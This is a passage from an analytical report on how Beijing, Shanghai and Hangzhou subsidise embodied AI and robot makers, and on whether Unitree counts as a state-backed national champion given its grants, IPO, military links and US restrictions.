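Beijing's best-known computing subsidy is a voucher that covers half the cost of renting graphics processors to train AI, up to 30 million yuan, but the Beijing bureau's *算力券政策申报说明* (2026) limits this rate to "new-type research institutions". An ordinary company can get at most 20 percent, up to 5 million yuan, and only if it has a contract worth at least 20 million yuan and a project that is on an MIIT list or fits one of the city's AI plans. The ceiling is 1 million yuan for open-source projects and 300,000 yuan for newly registered AI models. A humanoid maker in E-Town that rented 20 million yuan worth of processors between January and March 2026 would receive up to 4 million yuan if it met the conditions for the 5 million ceiling.

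E-Town also has a voucher, which covers up to 30 percent of the rental cost and no more than 20 million yuan per company a year, according to the zone's guide to its 2026 computing vouchers. This would add 6 million yuan, bringing the total to 10 million. That is half the bill, the most that Beijing's rules allow from all levels of government combined. A research institution with the same contract could get the full 10 million from the city, but then E-Town could add nothing.

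The total subsidy also depends on timing, because the city's scheme covered computing delivered from 8 September 2025 to 31 March 2026, while E-Town's ran from January to June. If the company had spread the same rental evenly over E-Town's six months, the city would have paid only 2 million yuan and the total would have fallen to 8 million. E-Town's vouchers also come from a yearly pool of 100 million yuan, so five companies receiving the maximum would use it up.

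Beijing also pays companies for placing new robots with their first users. Under the bureau's *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明* (2026), the award is up to 500,000 yuan per product, but no more than the product cost to develop and make. A company with three qualifying robots that cost 400,000, 700,000 and 900,000 yuan would receive 400,000, 500,000 and 500,000 yuan, or 1.4 million in total. Each company can receive at most 2 million yuan a year, which is four awards at the full rate. The robots must also pass third-party tests. A humanoid for factory work, for example, has to move at 1.5 metres per second, lift five kilograms with one arm and operate for two hours. The scheme's catalogue lists 105 kinds of robot, including a pancake maker, and gives humanoids no special priority.

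The company could therefore hope for 11.4 million yuan. The advertised ceilings total 82 million (30 million for research, 30 million for the city's voucher, 20 million for E-Town's and 2 million for first use), but no ordinary company could collect that much because it doesn't qualify for the largest voucher. The schemes can also exclude each other. A robot that has received other city money is not eligible for the first-use award, so a city research grant for that robot would rule the award out. Officials might also count a computing voucher as support for the robot whose AI it helped train, which would put the 1.4 million at risk. Sun and Nye are right that a Beijing little giant has access to more than a dozen kinds of support, but it can't collect the maximum from each.

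Under its voucher rules, Beijing also won't subsidise computing equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. The rules name no brand, but this could make the vouchers less useful to companies that train their robots on Nvidia's chips.

### Shanghai

Shanghai's plan for 2025 to 2028 aims to raise the output of its core embodied AI industry above $7.3 billion (about 50 billion yuan) by 2027, according to Sun and Nye. It offers computing vouchers and up to $7.3 million (about 50 million yuan) for a single research project, compared with Beijing's 30 million yuan.

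The city also has one of China's best-known robot training centres, which national and local authorities built together. Luna Sun's *How China's government is supercharging the rise of humanoid robots* describes 102 humanoids from ten companies learning to make beds, wash dishes, tighten bolts and weld there, on a floor of 4,000 square metres. Together, the companies could collect more varied data than any of them could alone, provided that they can use it across their different robots.

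State investors have put money into Shanghai's leading humanoid makers. Shanghai State-Owned Capital Investment backs AgiBot. Fourier received nearly $120 million in state investment, according to Sun and Nye. That is more than 15 times the largest research grant in the city's plan. The venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco also invested in Fourier.

The announced size of a city's funds can be much larger than the amount the city spends, as in Shanghai. In January 2026, its three main industry funds, which cover chips, biomedicine and AI, selected 17 sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan. The city's funds planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan, or about a fifth, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Only six of the sub-funds were for AI, and robots are just one part of that field.

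By the end of March, the three funds had approved investments of more than 50 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press's update on Shanghai's funds (2026). Of the 8.2 billion yuan approved in the first quarter, only 200 million was for direct investment in companies. The other 8 billion was for sub-funds, which still had to find companies to invest in. Adding up the city's funds and their sub-funds would also count some money twice. A separate fund for "future industries" is simpler to interpret. China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025) describes it as 10 billion yuan of purely government money, but it has 15 years to run and is not only for robots.

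### Hangzhou

Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, focuses more on preparing companies for the stock market. In 2025 its financial regulator published a list of 315 companies from various industries that it wanted to help go public. Sun and Nye report that state-backed funds invest in such companies before they go public and that government agencies help organise each stage. A place on the list is not itself a grant, and a company still has to satisfy the stock exchange and find investors.

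Deep Robotics, another Hangzhou robot maker, raised $73 million in 2025 from a group led by the investment firm Fortune Capital and the China Reform Fund. The group included the Zhejiang provincial government's Fuzhe Fund and Beijing's robot fund. Not all of the money was support from Hangzhou, and a city's fund can invest outside its own city, as Beijing's did here.

According to APCO, Hangzhou also has a national pilot base for embodied AI applications, meant to help companies along the supply chain work together. In the first quarter of 2026, the city's embodied AI companies closed 24 funding deals, compared with 44 in Shenzhen, 40 in Beijing and 38 in Shanghai. These figures include private investment, so they are a poor measure of how much each government contributed.

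### Do the cities waste money by competing?

Critics, including the central government, complain that cities copy one another and bid for the same companies. There is good evidence of copying. Beijing's first round of first-use awards, in 2023, offered up to 500,000 yuan per product and 2 million per company. Longgang's 2025 scheme has the same two figures, although it applies the lower one to a company's first sales. The goals are similar too. Anhui province proposed a robot industry with 100 billion yuan in revenue by 2027, the same figure as Beijing's cluster, while Xiamen is aiming for 30 billion and Tianjin 20 billion by 2028. Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, has a yearly pool of over 300 million yuan for embodied AI, according to the Tianhe District government's *New policies fuel embodied intelligence robot industry with 300+ million yuan* (2026).

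Bidding for an established company is especially wasteful. If a city pays a robot maker to move from a neighbouring province, the company's shareholders gain, but China has no more robots than before. In its 2025 opinions, the State Council therefore forbade governments from setting up funds to attract companies and told local governments not to run duplicate funds in the same field.

Defenders reply that the regions have different strengths. Yuyuan Tantian cites Beijing's focus on chips, basic software and large AI models, Zhejiang's on smart products and Guangdong's on combining AI with robots. Rivalry can also spread risk, because a single national fund might have rejected some of the companies that cities chose to back. Beijing backed Galbot, Shanghai backed AgiBot and Fourier, and Hefei, the capital of Anhui, joined a $200 million round for LimX Dynamics of Shenzhen.

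This defence is convincing when cities fund young companies with different technology, but much weaker when a tenth city offers the same grants for the same kind of robot. Cities could also learn from one another, for example, whether a first-use award leads to more repeat orders than a buyer's discount, but they would need to publish their results as readily as their targets.

The NDRC tried to reduce the overlap with rules posted in January 2026, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*. Each province must list the industries its funds may concentrate on, and regions with many similar funds should adjust or merge them. But existing funds can run until their terms end, which may be years away. The provision on overlapping funds also applies only within a region, so Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou can each keep a fund for the same kind of robot.

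## How far Unitree is a national champion

Unitree has received little of this money as cash, but it still looks to many observers like a national champion, a company that a state favours and relies on to lead a strategic industry. In *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*, Gordon (2026) calls it "something akin to a national champion". No Chinese law defines the term, so how well it fits depends on how much Unitree has received and how much the state needs it.

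### Grants and tax relief

Unitree received 32 million yuan in direct government grants from 2022 to September 2025, according to the prospectus figures in Sun and Nye. That is less than 2 percent of its revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2025, which was about 1.72 billion yuan, and including 2022 sales would make the share smaller. Unitree's stock market listing raised about 190 times as much as the grants.

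Tax relief was larger, at 76 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025 alone. That equaled about 6.5 percent of Unitree's revenue for the period and nearly 18 percent of its profit excluding one-off items. Both percentages are estimates based on 2026 results. Revenue rose 55.71 percent to 1,817 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, which puts the 2025 figure at about 1,167 million (1,817 ÷ 1.5571). Profit excluding one-off items fell 19 percent to 349 million yuan over the same months, according to Yicai Global, which implies about 431 million in 2025.

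However, any qualifying company can claim the same three kinds of tax relief, so a maker of medical scanners could too. Certified high-tech firms pay 15 percent corporate income tax instead of the usual 25. The "super-deduction" lets a company subtract 200 yuan from its taxable profit for every 100 yuan it spends on research. China also refunds some value-added tax, for example on software that a company developed itself. The 76 million yuan is evidence that China's tax system favours technology companies, but not that officials singled out Unitree.

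Sun and Nye call the grants and tax relief "merely the visible edge" of a much larger state campaign. They have a point about timing, since a small grant can matter a lot to a young company. Unitree lost 11 million yuan in 2023, and a third of the grants would have roughly covered that loss. State help could also take forms other than grants. According to ChinaTalk, Hangzhou's Binjiang District has approved Unitree's plan to build the first factory it will own there. A discount on the land would be valuable, though there is no evidence that the district offered one.

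### Whether subsidies explain the prices

If Unitree lost all its grants and tax relief and passed the whole cost on to customers, its prices would rise by 8 or 9 percent. The basic G1 would then cost about 92,000 yuan ($13,000), still less than half the price of comparable foreign robots. Unitree's accounts therefore do not support the argument of Congressman Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, that state subsidies make its robots "artificially cheap" (Ripon Advance, *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, 2026).

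Unitree's gross margins of about 60 percent are also hard to reconcile with the accusation. In 2025, production costs were only 37 percent of what it charged for humanoids. If hidden subsidies to suppliers had cut those costs by a third, production without the subsidies would have cost 55 percent of the price, still leaving a gross margin of 45 percent. Even after research and marketing expenses, Unitree's 2025 profit before one-off items was 591 million yuan, or 35 percent of revenue.

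A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. In its listing documents, Unitree credits "favorable policies" with helping Chinese robot makers produce quickly and control costs, as Kharon notes. Decades of support for electronics and electric cars probably did make motors and batteries cheaper. But every Chinese robot maker can buy those parts, and so can many foreign ones.

### Who owns the company

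Wang Xingxing held 23.8 percent of Unitree's shares and nearly 69 percent of the votes before the listing, according to Grishin Robotics' *Unitree Robotics files for IPO on Shanghai stock market* (2026). Some of his shares carry extra votes. The newly issued shares make up 10 percent of the company, so they cannot have reduced his voting power below about 62 percent. The other investors include Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent and several state-backed funds, but none can outvote him.

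More state investors bought shares in the listing itself. According to the allotment notice in China Securities Journal (2026), the buyers included China's national social security fund and the investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom. Together they paid about 549 million yuan for 0.9 percent of Unitree. The AI company DeepSeek and a Tencent affiliate also bought shares this way.

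This was 17 times the value of the grants, but it was not a subsidy, because the state investors paid the same price as everyone else. If anything, they received a favour, since the shares were worth more than five times as much by the end of the first day of trading, although the state investors have to hold theirs for at least a year. They may be more useful to Unitree as customers than as shareholders, because its robot dogs already carry out inspections in places such as power grids and pipelines.

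### A fast listing and a volatile share price

The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it 73 days later, a record according to 张. Caixin's *Robotics Startup Unitree Launches $620 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026) counts 104 days for the whole approval process and presents it as part of Beijing's effort to speed up listings for "champions" in AI and robotics while other companies face closer scrutiny. But neither count includes the preliminary review Unitree had already gone through. Unitree was also an easier case than most robot makers because it made a profit.

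The speed probably reflects official preference, but more for a group of strategic industries than for Unitree alone. The memory-chip maker CXMT had listed on the exchange's STAR Market for technology companies three weeks earlier, and its shares also rose 460 percent on their first day. Gordon explains that mainland regulators try to keep the prices of new shares low to protect small investors.

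Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each and raised about 6.1 billion yuan, more than the 4.2 billion it had planned. That price was already 219 times Unitree's 2025 earnings per share, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). On 19 August the shares opened at 1,100 yuan and closed at 845, which valued the company at about $50 billion, according to *Unitree, China robot maker, surges in stock market debut amid AI boom* (2026). Gordon's figure of $66 billion fits the opening price better. At the closing price, the new shares would have raised 34 billion yuan, so the low offer price benefited the first buyers much more than Unitree.

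Unitree's shares fell to 404 yuan on 15 October and briefly recovered to 809 on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* that they rose by the daily limit of 20 percent on 23 November to close at 708 yuan. That day, the NDRC and three other government departments published a plan encouraging the use of service robots in elderly care. The day before, regulators had announced measures to stop a wider fall in share prices. Shares in other robot companies jumped too, so investors seem to have been betting on policy for the whole industry.

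In the third quarter of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose 70 percent to 665 million yuan, while net profit fell 17 percent to 113 million. Profit fell mainly because research spending grew by about 91 million yuan, roughly four times the fall in profit. The extra spending looks deliberate, but the share price leaves little room for it to fail. In late October, the shares traded at 465 times earnings, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general equipment, according to Yicai Global.

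### Who buys the robots

According to Unitree's prospectus, research and education brought in 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, while industry brought in only 9 percent. Most of the rest came from shops, tourist sites and performances, where customers mainly want the robots for show. Robot dogs have more practical uses, such as inspecting subway tunnels. The largest corporate customer is the private online retailer JD.com.

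Foreign customers also provided more than 35 percent of Unitree's total revenue throughout the period covered by the prospectus, and 43.65 percent of revenue from its main business in 2025, according to China Daily. The United States alone accounted for 18 percent of revenue that year. With so much revenue from abroad, Unitree probably does not depend on the Chinese state for its sales.

Still, public money probably pays for a large part of the demand within China, where the state runs most universities. Unitree does not publish the share, but if Chinese and foreign customers bought humanoids for the same purposes, Chinese research and education would account for roughly 41 percent of humanoid revenue (56.35 percent of 73.6 percent). Some of these buyers are private laboratories, which lowers the public share, while purchases by state-owned industrial firms and local governments raise it.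 The publicly funded share of humanoid revenue is therefore probably a little below half.

It is less clear whether these purchases are a form of support. A public university that buys a G1 because it is the cheapest suitable robot is acting much like the American universities that have bought Unitree's robots for years. But when research budgets grow because Beijing has made embodied AI a priority, Unitree's sales also increase, even if nobody tells universities which robot to choose. This kind of help could be worth far more than 32 million yuan.

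Research demand could also run out. HSBC analysts, quoted by Gordon, warned in July that the surge in humanoid shipments was unlikely to last another one or two years without much better AI. If laboratories buy fewer robots before factories buy more, Unitree would depend more than it does now on orders from state companies, and so on the government.

### Official recognition

The case for calling Unitree a champion is stronger on prestige. In 2025 Wang received a rare invitation to a meeting with Xi Jinping, alongside the founders of Alibaba, BYD and DeepSeek. Unitree's humanoids have also danced and performed martial arts at the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show, before hundreds of millions of viewers. According to Kharon, Unitree attributed a surge in domestic orders partly to brand recognition from the gala and partly to government support for the industry.

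Unitree's other honours are less exclusive. Thousands of companies hold the "little giant" title. Wang is a vice chairman of MIIT's standards committee, but so is Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot, which also has state backing.

Unitree is one of the state's favourites, but the state does not rely on it alone. COMAC, the state-owned aircraft maker, is a national champion in the full sense, because China has no other maker of large passenger jets and the government could hardly let it fail. If Unitree failed, China would lose its most famous robot maker, but AgiBot, UBTech and many others could continue. MIIT wanted two or three leading companies from the start.

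### Links to the military

Kharon reports that Unitree's robot dogs have taken part in drills with soldiers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Unitree denies selling to the army. Both can be true, because the dogs are cheap and widely available, and a military unit could buy them through a dealer. In 2022 Unitree also pledged "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so", but the pledge is hard to enforce once a dealer has sold a robot. Unitree's prospectus does not mention military uses.

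Kharon also connects Unitree with the "Robot Wolf", an armed four-legged machine that the PLA uses in urban warfare drills. In March 2026, Unitree and a transport data company called Baweitong released a robot dog for firefighters. A month earlier, Baweitong had signed a cooperation agreement with the wolf's maker, which belongs to a state-owned arms group. This link through a shared partner does not show that the wolf contains any of Unitree's technology.

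The evidence from defence universities is also indirect. Sun and Nye describe a purchase of humanoid parts by Beihang University, which has close ties to the armed forces and has been under American export restrictions since 2001. Its School of Astronautics paid 209,000 yuan for 29 motors, computing modules, 3D radar systems and control units. Sun and Nye think these parts exceed normal teaching needs and would suit defence research. But 29 motors are about enough for one humanoid, and civilian laboratories use similar sensors and computers. Sun and Nye also do not identify Unitree as the supplier.

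They make a stronger argument that the armed forces could benefit from Unitree's knowledge without buying anything from the company, because Wang sits on the standards committee with representatives of a defence conglomerate and defence universities. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to AgiBot and the committee's other civilian members.

### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, the US Defense Department added Unitree to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". It had published a similar list in February but soon withdrew it without explanation. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites as grounds that SASAC indirectly owns part of Unitree and is indirectly affiliated with it, and that Unitree received state assistance as a little giant. Supplying the army is not among the stated grounds. The notice describes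 the drone maker JOUAV as directly affiliated with the PLA, but makes no such claim about Unitree.

These are weak grounds for calling a company military in the ordinary sense. The department does not identify the SASAC stake, and thousands of other firms are little giants. The grounds may still be legally sufficient. American courts generally defer to the government on such decisions, and the department has so far successfully defended its use of the list, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

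The immediate legal effect is narrow. Since 30 June 2026, the department has not been allowed to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a year later it will also be banned from buying their products indirectly, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Private customers can still buy Unitree's robots. But the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) warns that listed companies may face a greater risk of Treasury restrictions, which would stop Americans from investing in them. Being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which Moolenaar's committee has also demanded, would probably hurt Unitree more, because it could cut off the Nvidia computers that some of its robots use.

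### Security flaws and the American import ban

Another American concern is that outsiders could take control of the robots or use them to spy. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1 robot dog. They later disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several newer models, including the G1, that could let a nearby attacker take over one robot and then spread to others. Unitree responded in September that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would send out updates.

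Moolenaar refers to "backdoors" in Chinese robots, which implies that someone put them there on purpose. The Bluetooth flaw looks more like careless engineering, since any skilled attacker could have used it. But a hospital or power station faces much the same danger whether or not the weakness is deliberate.

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States, stopped approving new mobile robots made in any foreign country. FCC (2026) cites risks of surveillance, hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. The Pentagon can grant exceptions. Beijing called the ban protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

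Unitree can still sell models that the FCC approved before the ban, so it will not lose its American revenue at once. The loss will grow as those models age, because newer robots such as the H2-X cannot enter the American market unless they already had approval or receive an exception. Unitree would then rely more on Chinese customers, and the ban could make it more of a national champion.

Moolenaar's GUARD Act would go further by writing restrictions on Chinese robots into law. According to the House Select Committee on China, national security agencies would have to review humanoids and quadrupeds from adversary countries, and the robots would automatically go onto the FCC's list of banned equipment after a year. The FCC's ban already does much of this for new models, but a later administration could reverse it more easily than a law.

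The bill has not yet become law. A House subcommittee approved it by voice vote on 1 September 2026, and the full Energy and Commerce Committee has to consider it next, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Advances Broadband Bills* (2026). The House had already put one part of it, a requirement for the Pentagon to start such a review, into the annual defence bill it passed on 22 July. The defence bill also contains a different "GUARD Act", which would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), but the full Senate had not.
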